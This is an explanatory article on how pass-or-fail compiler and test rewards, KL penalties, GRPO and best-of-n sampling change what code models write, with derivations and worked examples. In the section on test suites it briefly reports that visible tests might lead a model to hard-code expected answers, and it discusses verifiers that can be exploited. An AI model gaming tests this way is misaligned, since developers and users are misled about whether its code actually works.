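# How compiler and test rewards shift the output distribution of code-generating language models

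## How does a compiler or a test suite become a reward, and how is drift measured?

A code-generating language model takes a request, such as a programming exercise in plain English, and writes a program. Developers first train the model on large amounts of existing code, from which it learns how code usually continues. Code that looks right does not always work, but a machine can check it. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects malformed programs. A test suite runs the program on known inputs and compares the results with known answers. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's attempts receives a score, called the reward, based on these checks, and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well.

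Training with this reward makes more of the model's programs work, as intended. But it also changes the mix of programs the model writes, including their length, their variety, and features that no test checks. Researchers call this change drift, meaning the distance between what the model writes after training and what it wrote before.

### A model as a distribution over programs

Ask a language model the same thing twice and it will usually write two different programs. It builds each one token by token (a token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of either), and at every position it gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole program is the product of these, as Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, set out:

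π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is a program of n tokens, and π is the policy, which is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over programs. The base model, a, is the same model before reward training.

Even a confident model spreads its probability over many programs. If it gives every token of a 100-token program a probability of 0.95, the whole program has a probability of about 0.6 percent. The rest belongs to other programs, many of them trivial variants with a different variable name or an extra comment. How much of this variety a user sees depends on how tokens are chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it yields one fixed program. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, which the temperature setting sharpens or flattens before each draw. Studies that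 sample the same model at different temperatures therefore measure different distributions.

A verifier is any automatic check that accepts or rejects an output. The validity rate is the chance that the verifier accepts a program sampled from the model, which equals the sum of the probabilities of all the programs the verifier accepts.

### One training step

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) describe a typical loop in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*. They gave a three-billion-parameter model short Python exercises and had it write several solutions to each. Their software extracted the code from each reply and ran it against the exercise's tests in an isolated process, with a limit of 10 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. They converted the results into rewards, used the rewards to adjust the model's weights, and repeated the loop with the adjusted model.

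The adjustment needs a trick. Ordinary training works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the score, but a compiler's verdict has no slope to follow. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, needs only the slope of the model's own probabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives its update in a form that, for one sampled program, comes to:

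Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the model's weights, α is the step size, r is the reward and b is a baseline, usually an average of recent rewards. The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled program more probable. The weights move in that direction when r is above b and in the opposite direction when r is below it.

If the reward is 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one, and the baseline b is zero, rejected programs contribute nothing to the update. Their probability falls only because probabilities must sum to one. If b is the average reward, the update lowers their probability directly. Lambert shows that the choice of baseline doesn't change the expected update. Using the average reward does, however, remove much of the noise.

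Two features of this formula matter for drift. First, the model learns only from programs that it samples, so a correct solution with a probability of one in a million will almost never be reinforced. Second, in the simpler algorithms every token of an accepted program receives the same credit, so training reinforces the variable names, the comments and the choice of a loop over recursion along with the code that made the program pass.

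Most current work on code uses a descendant of REINFORCE, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of programs for the same prompt and scores each against its siblings:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

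The advantage Aᵢ replaces (r − b). Suppose the model writes four programs and one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The passing program has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing program has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, so the upward and downward pushes balance across the group. If three of the four had passed, each passing program would have an advantage of +0.58 and the failing one would have −1.73.

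If all four samples pass or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. When this happened, Batjargal and Tomuro drew as many as four more samples, and dropped the group if the rewards were still equal. Lambert reports that many developers filter their problems beforehand, keeping those that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups extra weight. One success among sixteen samples has an advantage of +3.87, compared with +0.94 without the division. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. Lambert notes that omitting it weakens the signal from hard problems where a rare success may matter most.

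GRPO also borrows a brake from PPO. Developers often take several update steps on one batch of samples, and the algorithm stops pushing a token once its probability has moved more than a set fraction in the desired direction since sampling. This clipping limits each round and puts no limit on the sum of many rounds. For the total there is a separate device, the KL penalty, which subtracts drift from the reward with a weight β. *Tulu 3* (2024) has the model maximise

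verifier reward − β · KL(π‖a)

where KL is the measure of distance explained below and a is the frozen copy from which this stage of training started.

### What the checks test

"It passes" can mean very different things. Consider the task of returning the second-largest distinct value in a list of whole numbers, and this attempt in Java:

```java
static int second(int[] a) {
    int[] b = a.clone();
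    Arrays.sort(b);
    return b[b.length - 2];
}
```

The function copies the list, sorts the copy and returns the second-to-last element. Small edits to its five lines make it pass one check and move on to the next. In this example, the visible tests are three short lists without repeated numbers, such as [4, 9, 7], for which the answer is 7. The hidden suite has many more cases, including [9, 9, 7], for which the answer is also 7.

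| Version of the function | Syntax check | Full compilation | Three visible tests | Hidden suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last statement lacks its closing square bracket | fails | fails | cannot run | cannot run |
| Last statement is `return b;` | passes | fails: a list where the function promises a number | cannot run | cannot run |
| Last statement is `return b[0];` | passes | passes | fails: returns the smallest value | fails |
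| As printed above | passes | passes | passes | fails: returns 9 for 9, 9, 7 |
| Second line is `int[] b = Arrays.stream(a).distinct().toArray();` | passes | passes | passes | passes |

A syntax check tests only whether the text follows the grammar of the language. Compiling a language like Java also checks that names exist and types are compatible. It doesn't test whether the function does its job, so `return 0;` would compile just as well. Python has no comparable type check unless developers add one, so a "compiles" reward for Python may mean little more than that the file parses.

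Test suites also vary widely, both in size and in whether the model sees them. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used two collections of Python problems that are still common in this field. MBPP, a set of short exercises, has three tests per problem, and the usual prompt shows them to the model. APPS, which gathers problems from coding websites, has about 21 tests per problem and keeps the full set hidden. Le and colleagues noted that MBPP's visible tests might occasionally lead a model to hard-code the expected answers with an if-statement.

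No test suite is a perfect verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer, from false negatives, where it rejects a right one. The printed function is a false positive because it passes the three visible tests but is wrong. A correct program that takes eleven seconds is a false negative if the time limit is ten.

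### Binary and graded rewards

A reward is binary when the whole check yields a single yes or no. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses this form to describe GRPO for mathematics, with a reward of 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and 0 for any other. For code, a program usually gets a binary reward of 1 only if it passes every test. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lets the verifier return any whole number from 0 to K, so the binary reward is the case K = 1.

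Graded rewards give partial credit. Batjargal and Tomuro set the reward to the share of tests passed, minus a penalty for syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. Le and colleagues gave −1.0 to a program that does not compile, −0.6 to one that crashes, −0.3 to one that runs but fails a test, and +1.0 to one that passes every test.

Partial credit changes what the model learns because it can reinforce programs that fail a test. If the four programs in a GRPO group pass none, one, two and all three of their tests, a binary reward reinforces only the correct program (the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73). A reward equal to the share of tests passed also reinforces the program that passes two (−1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34). The scheme of Le and colleagues has the same property. Their baseline was the reward of the model's greedy output, so if that output did not compile (−1.0), a sample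 that ran but failed a test (−0.3) counted as an improvement of 0.7. They wanted this because it let the model explore imperfect programs. On hard problems, a graded reward also lets the model learn from a group in which no program passes every test. But it means that training no longer favors only programs that the verifier accepts. According to Cai and colleagues, many systems reduce the reward to 0 or 1 to make the verifier harder to exploit.

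In 2022, CodeRL, from Salesforce Research, trained a code model of 770 million parameters with unit-test rewards and a critic that predicted which of the four outcomes a program would have. CompCoder, PPOCoder and RLCF, from the same period, used compiler feedback. The large models of those years learned mostly from human preferences, through a reward model, a network trained to imitate human ratings. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* kept the objective of that method, replaced the reward model with a verification function, and called the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It applied RLVR to mathematics and instruction following. DeepSeek-R1 applied the approach to mathematics and code at far larger scale in January 2025, and a long series of reasoning models followed. Lambert records that many of their developers removed the KL penalty because training runs had grown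 longer, verifiers seemed harder to exploit than reward models, and the penalty kept the model from exploring. Without the penalty, no term in the objective ties the model to its starting point, so its drift has to be measured afterwards.

### KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt it is

KL(π‖a) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / a(y) )

with the sum running over all programs y. It compares the two probabilities of each program on a logarithmic scale and averages the result, weighting each program by how often the first-named model writes it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The value is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

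Suppose that only three programs are possible.

| Program | Base model a | Trained model π | Term in KL(π‖a) | Term in KL(a‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.529 | −0.294 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.108 | +0.361 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.030 | +0.599 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.391 nats | 0.666 nats |

For the same two models, KL(π‖a) is 0.39 nats and KL(a‖π) is 0.67. Program C accounts for most of the gap. The trained model has almost stopped writing C, which has little effect on KL(π‖a), an average over the trained model's own output, but a large effect on KL(a‖π), an average over the base model's. If C's probability fell to zero and its last percentage point went to B, KL(π‖a) would be 0.42 and KL(a‖π) would be infinite. Such zeros occur in the filtered model, which is the base model with all rejected outputs removed and the rest rescaled, so every program the verifier rejects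 has probability zero.

Unless stated otherwise, drift below means KL(π‖a), with the trained model first. Lambert calls this direction reverse KL, and the usual KL penalty uses it. A study of forgetting by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which Lambert summarises, puts the base model first instead.

There are too many possible programs to sum over, so researchers estimate the sum from samples. The direction of the KL divergence determines which model they sample from. For KL(π‖a), they draw programs from the trained model and average ln π(y) − ln a(y). For KL(a‖π), they must draw from the base model. Averaging the same difference over a fixed set of human solutions estimates neither quantity. Single samples are noisy and can be negative. For example, a draw of program B contributes ln(0.09 / 0.30) = −1.20. Batjargal and Tomuro, like many others, used an estimator that cannot go below zero.

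Units cause more confusion than direction. Because a program's probability is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and so is the drift. Some studies report that sum, the drift per program. Others divide by length and report the drift per token. To convert:

drift per program = drift per token × average program length in tokens

Multiplying the per-token drift by the average program length gives the exact mean drift per program if the per-token figure pools all tokens from all programs. The rule fails if a study first averages within each program and then across programs. For example, a 50-token program at 0.010 nats per token totals 0.5 nats, and a 200-token program at 0.002 totals 0.4, so the mean is 0.45 nats per program. The pooled rate is 0.9 / 250 = 0.0036 nats per token, and multiplying it by the average length of 125 tokens gives 0.45. Averaging the two programs'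 rates instead gives 0.006, which would produce 0.75.

The difference can change how a result is interpreted. Batjargal and Tomuro report a KL divergence of 0.0024 from the starting model after five rounds of GRPO, for solutions of about 180 tokens, but they do not say whether this is per token or per program. It would be almost no change per program, but if it is per token, it amounts to 0.43 nats per program, slightly more than the divergence between the two columns of probabilities in the table above. A second run, in which the model also learned to compare and repair programs, reached 0.0822, about 34 times as much. Its solutions had shrunk to 95 tokens, so if both figures are per token, the divergence per program was only about 18 times as large.

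### Entropy, pass@k and syntax trees

KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution moved, but not whether it became narrower or just different. Entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π(y), measures the spread of a single distribution. In the three-program example, it falls from 1.03 nats to 0.36, which is roughly like going from a choice among 2.8 equally likely programs to a choice among 1.4. Studies usually report entropy per token, so the caution about units applies here too.

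The common measure of results is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples for a problem passes all its tests. It sometimes rises steeply with k. Le and colleagues' models solved just over 2 percent of APPS problems with one sample and about 20 percent with a thousand. Measuring pass@k at larger k can also reveal a loss of variety that pass@1 misses. If a base model solves each of two problems 30 percent of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other, pass@1 rises from 30 to 50 percent but pass@10 falls from 97 to 50 percent.

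Researchers measure variety among programs by comparing syntax trees, the nested structures a parser produces from code. Counting different texts is a poor measure because renaming a variable produces a new text. The number of nodes in a tree measures a program's size regardless of its layout, and the share of subtrees that two programs have in common measures their overlap. Tree overlap is still only a proxy for similarity, since two programs can carry out the same algorithm with quite different trees.

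## Which distribution over programs does a pass-or-fail reward aim at?

A pass-or-fail reward alone does not determine a single target distribution. If an accepted program earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a model's average reward is its validity rate. Every distribution containing only accepted programs therefore earns the maximum, whether it includes one of them or all of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as flat over this set of distributions.

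Suppose a prompt has only five possible programs and the verifier accepts three of them. The base model writes an accepted program with probability 0.28 + 0.21 + 0.07 = 0.56, which matches the starting rate in a 2021 experiment on compilable code. The last three columns of the table show distributions that training could reach.

| Program | Verifier | Base model | Only A | Equal shares | Filtered model |
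|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts | 0.28 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | accepts | 0.21 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| C | accepts | 0.07 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| D | rejects | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | rejects | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward | | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drift, in nats | | 0 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

All three earn a reward of 1, but they behave differently when used. If program A passes the tests but is wrong, a user of the "only A" model can ask a hundred times and never see B or C.

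Training without a KL penalty maximizes this flat objective, so the starting weights, the step size and random sampling determine which distribution the model learns.

### The filtered model

One fully valid distribution stands out for a different reason: it is the closest to the base model. Write A₁ for the base model's validity rate and A₀ = 1 − A₁ for its rejection rate. The filtered model is

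p*(y) = a(y) / A₁ if the verifier accepts y, and 0 if it does not.

In the example, filtering multiplies the probability of every accepted program by 1/0.56 = 1.79, so program A remains four times as likely as program C.

The proof that no fully valid distribution lies closer takes a few lines. Let q be any distribution that contains only accepted programs. For each of those programs a(y) = A₁ · p*(y), so

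KL(q‖a) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / (A₁ · p*(y)) ) = KL(q‖p*) + ln(1/A₁)

The last term is the same for every q, and KL(q‖p*) reaches its minimum of zero only when q is p*. The filtered model is therefore the unique minimizer, and its drift is −ln A₁, or 0.58 nats for A₁ = 0.56. The distribution in the "only A" column has a drift of the same 0.58 nats plus another 0.69 for dropping B and C.

This result gives a reason to treat p* as the ideal outcome of pass-or-fail training. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses p* as an explicit training target because it removes every wrong answer and otherwise preserves the base model's diversity.

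Sampling from the base model until the verifier accepts is a way to draw from the filtered model without training. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this takes 1/A₁ attempts on average, which is fewer than two at A₁ = 0.56 and a hundred at A₁ = 0.01. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the same target in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, but their models almost never succeeded at first on two of the three tasks. Sampling until success took too much compute there, so they had the model revise its failed answers instead.

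The number of attempts needed to get a pass also gives an estimate of the drift. If attempt M is the first to pass, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first attempt passes. Beirami and colleagues prove that this sum averages exactly −ln A₁, so the estimate doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

Filtering can change what the code typically looks like even though it preserves the relative probabilities of accepted programs. Suppose half of the base model's programs are short and 80 percent of those compile, while only 32 percent of the long half compile. The overall rate is again 0.56, but short programs make up 0.40/0.56 = 71 percent of the filtered model's output. A trained model may therefore write shorter code only because training filtered out programs that fail. To tell whether training did more than that, the trained model's output should be compared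 with the base model's accepted programs rather than with all of the base model's programs.

### The optimum of reward minus penalty

A KL penalty breaks the tie among fully valid distributions. With it, training maximizes

J(π) = μ − β · KL(π‖a)

where μ is the validity rate of the policy π. The optimum is the tilted distribution

p_β(y) = a(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of program y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, write out how far a policy lies from it:

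KL(π‖p_β) = KL(π‖a) − μ/β + ln Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖p_β)

The first term does not depend on the policy, so J is highest where KL(π‖p_β) is zero, which happens only if π equals p_β. Among any limited set of distributions, such as those that one network can represent, the one with the smallest KL(π‖p_β) has the highest J. Dymetman concludes that training with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, and Kruszewski and colleagues show that the two problems have the same gradient up to a constant factor.

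With a binary reward, the tilt multiplies the probability of every accepted program by e^(1/β)/Z and that of every rejected program by 1/Z, where the normalizing constant is Z = A₀ + A₁e^(1/β). This changes the split between the two groups but keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same.

Graded rewards are less simple. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a program that passes two of three tests has its weight multiplied by e^(2/(3β)) before normalization. At β = 0.51, this factor is about 3.7, compared with 7.1 for a full pass and 1 for no passes. As β shrinks, partial passes disappear from the optimum, which approaches the base model's distribution restricted to programs with the highest reward.

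### Validity, penalty and drift

For a binary reward, A₁ and β determine the validity rate at the optimum:

μ = A₁e^(1/β) / (A₀ + A₁e^(1/β))

The tilt multiplies the odds of passing, which are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, by e^(1/β), so it adds 1/β to the log-odds. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) gives the same additive rule for decoding with a verifier and also includes the sampling temperature, which sets the starting log-odds. A₁ therefore has to be the validity rate measured at the temperature at which the model is sampled.

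Solving for β gives the penalty weight needed to reach a chosen validity rate:

1/β = ln( μ/(1 − μ) ) + ln( A₀/A₁ )

And the least drift with which any policy can reach validity μ is

κ(μ) = μ · ln(μ/A₁) + (1 − μ) · ln( (1 − μ)/A₀ )

To see where this minimum comes from, split the draw of a program into two stages. The draw lands either among the accepted programs or among the rejected ones, and then on a particular program within that group. KL divergence adds up over such stages:

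KL(π‖a) = κ(μ) + μ · KL(π₊‖p*) + (1 − μ) · KL(π₋‖a₋)

Here π₊ is the policy restricted to accepted programs and rescaled, π₋ is the policy restricted to rejected programs, and a₋ is the base model restricted to rejected programs. The last two terms measure how much the policy changes the relative probabilities of programs within each group. Their sum is zero for the tilted distribution and positive for every other policy with the same validity rate. The measured drift is therefore κ(μ), the part required by the higher validity rate, plus a remainder that the higher rate does not require.

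For A₁ = 0.56, a target of 90 percent validity requires 1/β = ln 9 + ln(0.44/0.56) = 2.197 − 0.241 = 1.956, or β of about 0.51. The least drift that reaches this target is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.56) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.44) = 0.427 − 0.148 = 0.28 nats. The table includes other targets and, for comparison, a base model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

| Target validity | β, from A₁ = 0.56 | Least drift (nats) | β, from A₁ = 0.01 | Least drift (nats) |
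|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.89 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 3.82 |
| 99% | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 4.50 |
| 100% | limit β → 0 | 0.58 | limit β → 0 | 4.61 |

Raising validity from 90 to 100 percent adds about as much drift as raising it from the initial 56 percent to 90. This is because the slope of κ, which equals 1/β at the optimum, increases with validity. One more percentage point adds about 0.02 nats near 90 percent and more than 0.04 near 99 percent. The slope grows without limit as validity approaches 100 percent, but the total drift approaches a finite value, −ln A₁.

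The size of the shift depends far more on the model's starting pass rate than on the last few percentage points. A base model whose programs almost always compile needs to change little, but one that solves a hard problem one time in a hundred must multiply the probability of its successes by 100 to become fully valid, a shift of 4.6 nats. These figures are per program. Over 200 tokens, 0.58 nats averages less than 0.003 nats per token, and 4.6 nats averages 0.023.

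### As the penalty shrinks

As β approaches zero, e^(1/β) grows without bound, so the share of rejected programs shrinks to zero and the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model. Dymetman calculates that the total variation distance between the two (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) equals 1 − μ, the share of rejected programs remaining in the tilted distribution, and that the divergence KL(p*‖p_β) equals −ln μ. Both go to zero as β does. At 90 percent validity, they are 0.10 and 0.105 nats, respectively.

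In the opposite order, the divergence KL(p_β‖p*) is infinite for every positive β, so it never shrinks. An ordinary language model π gives every token nonzero probability at every position, so it gives nonzero probability to a program with a missing bracket. The filtered model p* gives that program zero probability, and one such program is enough to make KL(π‖p*) infinite.

A developer who takes p* as the ideal cannot train a model by minimizing KL(π‖p*), because it is infinite for every ordinary model, good or bad. KL(p*‖π) avoids this problem because it averages only over accepted programs, but estimating it requires samples from p* or a way to reweight the model's own samples.

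The objective has a single best distribution at any positive β, however small, but when β is exactly zero, all distributions over valid programs score equally. Kruszewski and colleagues observe that no safeguard for diversity then remains. Even when β is positive, a small value gives the filtered model only a slight advantage. In the five-program example, it scores higher than the "only A" model by β times the difference in their drift, which is 0.69 nats. At β = 0.01 that advantage is 0.007, less than the reward for one extra percentage point of validity. The filtered model is still the optimum in theory, but in a small numerical experiment by Dymetman, with a model too simple to represent p*, the optimum put almost all its probability on a single output.

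### Why β is hard to compare between papers

The same β has different effects on different base models. Dymetman calculates the β needed to reach 90 percent validity from three starting points. The last two columns of the table follow from the formulas above.

| Base validity A₁ | β for 90% validity | Least drift (nats) | Validity at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 88% |
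| 0.9 | infinite | 0 | 98.5% |

The infinite value means that the base model already meets the target, so the ideal penalty keeps it unchanged. Two papers that both report β = 0.5 may therefore be aiming at different validity rates, one at 45 percent and the other at 98.5 percent. Dymetman recommends choosing μ rather than β, estimating A₁ from a batch of base-model samples, and computing β from μ and A₁.

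The scale of the reward also matters, because the optimum depends only on the gap between the pass and fail rewards, divided by β. A system that gives +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure has twice the gap of one that gives 1 and 0, so it needs twice the β to have the same optimum.

When β is small, the formula predicts almost the same validity for different values of β. With β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000, and the optimum is 99.6 percent validity even for a base model with A₁ = 0.01. Lowering β to 0.01 can raise that by at most another 0.4 points. If two training runs with these settings reach very different validity rates, the difference must come from how the training proceeds rather than from the ideal optimum.

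### Best-of-n as a reference point

Best-of-n sampling also raises validity without training. The developer draws n programs from the base model, runs the verifier on all of them, and returns an accepted one, if any. With a binary reward, the resulting output distribution is exactly a member of the tilted family. The general proof here is the author's own derivation, although Beirami and colleagues published one special case.

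All n attempts fail with probability A₀ⁿ, so the returned program is valid with probability

μ = 1 − A₀ⁿ

The reward is the same for all accepted programs, so best-of-n chooses among them at random. A returned program that passes therefore has the same distribution as a base-model program that passes, which is the filtered model, and likewise a returned program that fails has the same distribution as a base-model program that fails. Best-of-n thus rescales the probabilities of accepted programs by one factor and those of rejected programs by another, which produces a tilted distribution. Its drift is κ(μ), the least possible for its validity rate, and the equivalent penalty weight is β = 1/ln( (1 − A₀ⁿ) / (A₁A₀ⁿ⁻¹) ).

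With A₁ = 0.56 and n = 3 samples, validity is 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915 and drift is 0.31 nats, the same as at β = 0.47. Five samples raise validity to 98 percent and drift to 0.50 nats. With A₁ = 0.01, reaching 90 percent validity takes 230 samples.

The formula 1 − A₀ⁿ is also the base model's pass@n on the prompt, so anyone who can run the tests before answering can use best-of-n to raise pass@1 to that value. As n grows, best-of-n approaches sampling until the verifier accepts, which draws from the filtered model.

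Beirami and colleagues consider a special case with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and find a drift of ln 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. Substituting A₁ = ½ and μ = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ into κ gives the same expression. They use the example to correct the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers treat as exact, and prove that it is only an upper bound. The bound can be very loose for pass-or-fail rewards. At A₁ = 0.56 and n = 3, it gives 0.43 nats, while the true drift is 0.31. At n = 100 it gives 3.6 nats, although the drift can never exceed 0.58. Comparisons that rely on the formula therefore overstate how much best-of-n changes the output distribution.

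With more than two reward levels, best-of-n generally misses the best trade-off between reward and drift. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, each with a different reward, where best-of-n stays away from this optimum until n is about 50. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n comes close to the optimum in the limit, under assumptions about how the outputs arise. With a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-n matches the optimum exactly. Both preserve the proportions within the passing and failing groups, so the validity rate alone determines the distribution. With three reward levels, the distribution depends on two numbers, so best-of-n can differ from the optimum.

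This makes best-of-n a useful benchmark for a trained model. If we draw enough samples from the base model to match the trained model's validity rate, κ gives the drift required for that rate. Any further drift in the trained model comes from changes that the pass-or-fail signal did not require. The trained model is more efficient to use, though, because it needs only one sample per answer and no verifier.

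### Many prompts, each with its own validity rate

A real training set has thousands of prompts, and the base model may solve some almost always and others almost never. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore define a separate filtered model for each prompt, dividing by that prompt's acceptance rate. The formulas above then apply to each prompt separately, with the same β for all of them.

A shared β adds the same amount to every prompt's log-odds of validity, but the gains in percentage points are very uneven. With β = 0.51, a prompt at 56 percent validity rises to 90, one at 90 percent rises to 98.5, and one at 1 percent rises to only 6.7. The gain is largest for prompts in the middle range, and hard prompts stay hard unless β is much smaller.

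The drift needed for full validity is the average of −ln A₁ over prompts, which is larger than −ln of the average A₁ whenever A₁ varies across prompts. For example, if half the prompts have a validity rate of 0.99 and half have a rate of 0.13, the average rate is 0.56. The negative log of that average is 0.58 nats, but the drift needed is 1.03 nats. A study that reports only an overall pass rate therefore gives only a lower bound on the drift that a perfect filter would cause.

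GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation complicates the picture. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the ideal optimum for this case, ignoring clipping and assuming that the policy can take any form. Each round still multiplies all accepted outputs by one factor and all rejected outputs by another, so the result remains on the tilted family. But the shift in log-odds changes from 1/β to

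1 / ( β · √( p(1 − p) ) )

where p is the success rate on that prompt in the round before. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the effective penalty weight is thus β · √(p(1 − p)). That is half of β for a prompt at 50 percent and a tenth of β for one at 1 percent or 99 percent. At β = 0.51, the ideal optimum after one round lifts the prompt at 1 percent to nearly 100 percent instead of 6.7. Papers that use the same β with and without this division are therefore not aiming at the same distribution.

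Repeating the rounds produces a sequence of success rates for each prompt. Mroueh proves that if this sequence settles, it settles at a rate above the base model's, provided that the base rate is neither 0 nor 1. For some combinations of β and starting rate, the sequence can oscillate instead. A prompt with a base rate of zero stays at zero for any β, because there is no accepted output to rescale.

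In practice, low success rates cause problems even when they are above zero. With groups of 16 samples and a success rate of 1 percent, 85 percent of groups contain no success and so give GRPO no signal. The formula describes where training would end with unlimited samples.

Mroueh also trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems with β = 0.1, then tested it on 1,319 questions with 50 samples each. The average success rate rose from 21 to 37.5 percent in one pass over the training data. For a question with a base rate of 21 percent, even the formula without GRPO's division predicts more than 99.9 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the formula applies to the training prompts, not the test questions, and a real network shares its weights among all prompts. Still, the run stopped far short of the ideal optimum. On questions the starting model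 never solved, the success rate barely moved, as the theory predicts.

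## What happened when models were rewarded only for code that compiles?

*Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of training a model to write Python that compiles. The model wrote code without a prompt, so it had only one output distribution and there was only one filtered model to compare it with, which was the base model restricted to code that compiles. Rewarding the model only for compiling led to mostly one-line functions. Rewarding code that compiles according to its probability under the base model led to the same function every time. Training toward the filtered model changed the code much less.

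The dataset contained 713,000 functions from 150,000 Python files on GitHub, all of which compiled and had fewer than 128 tokens. A base model with the architecture of GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) was trained on part of it. The verifier was a routine from Python's standard library that the interactive interpreter uses to recognize valid input. It checks syntax without running the function's body, so a function that uses undefined names still passes.

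Every function in the training data compiled, but only 56 percent of the model's samples did. Ordinary training scores one token at a time, so a single missing bracket in a long function counts as a small error. For every sample to compile, the model's output distribution would have to move at least 0.58 nats, measured by KL divergence, from where it started.

### Three training rules

All three runs used 250 updates with a batch size of 2,048. They differed in the number that multiplies ∇ ln π(y), the direction that makes a sampled program y more probable. The verifier's output b(y) is 1 if y compiles and 0 if it doesn't. The score is P(y) = a(y) · b(y), where a(y) is the base model's probability of y.

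- The check reward is REINFORCE with b(y) as the reward.
- The score reward is REINFORCE with P(y) as the reward. It is meant to favor code that compiles and that the base model also finds likely.
- KL-DPG, short for KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient, minimizes KL(p*‖π), the distance from the filtered model p* to the policy. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman developed it for controlling text in natural language.

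In KL(p*‖π), only the term with ln π(y) depends on the policy's weights. Reducing this divergence therefore means raising ln π(y) on average over programs drawn from p*, which is ordinary supervised training on the filtered model's output. KL-DPG estimates that average without drawing from p* itself:

1. Start with two copies of the base model, the policy π and a sampling model q.
2. Draw a program y from q and run the verifier on it.
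3. Compute the importance weight P(y)/q(y), which is zero if y does not compile.
4. Change the policy's weights by α · P(y)/q(y) · ∇ ln π(y).
5. From time to time, estimate KL(p*‖π) and KL(p*‖q). If the policy is now closer to p* than the sampling model is, replace q with a copy of the policy.

The importance weight P(y)/q(y) corrects for sampling from q instead of p*. The sampling model generates y with probability q(y), so y contributes q(y) · P(y)/q(y) = P(y) = A₁ · p*(y) on average. The constant A₁ only rescales the step size. Replacing q with a model closer to p* makes sampling more efficient, because the new model generates less code that fails and the weights are more even. The comparison in step 5 prevents a policy that has moved away from p* from replacing q.

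On the first update, q is still the base model, so the importance weight is a(y)b(y)/a(y) = b(y). KL-DPG and the check reward therefore start with the same expected update and differ only once the model has changed. In the five-program example from earlier, suppose training has already made program A too likely. On average, each rule then has the same effect as a supervised step on some mix of accepted programs.

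| Program | Filtered model | Current model | Mix for the check reward | Mix for the score reward | Mix for KL-DPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 74% | 81% | 50% |
| B | 37.5% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 37.5% |
| C | 12.5% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 12.5% |
| D and E, which fail | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

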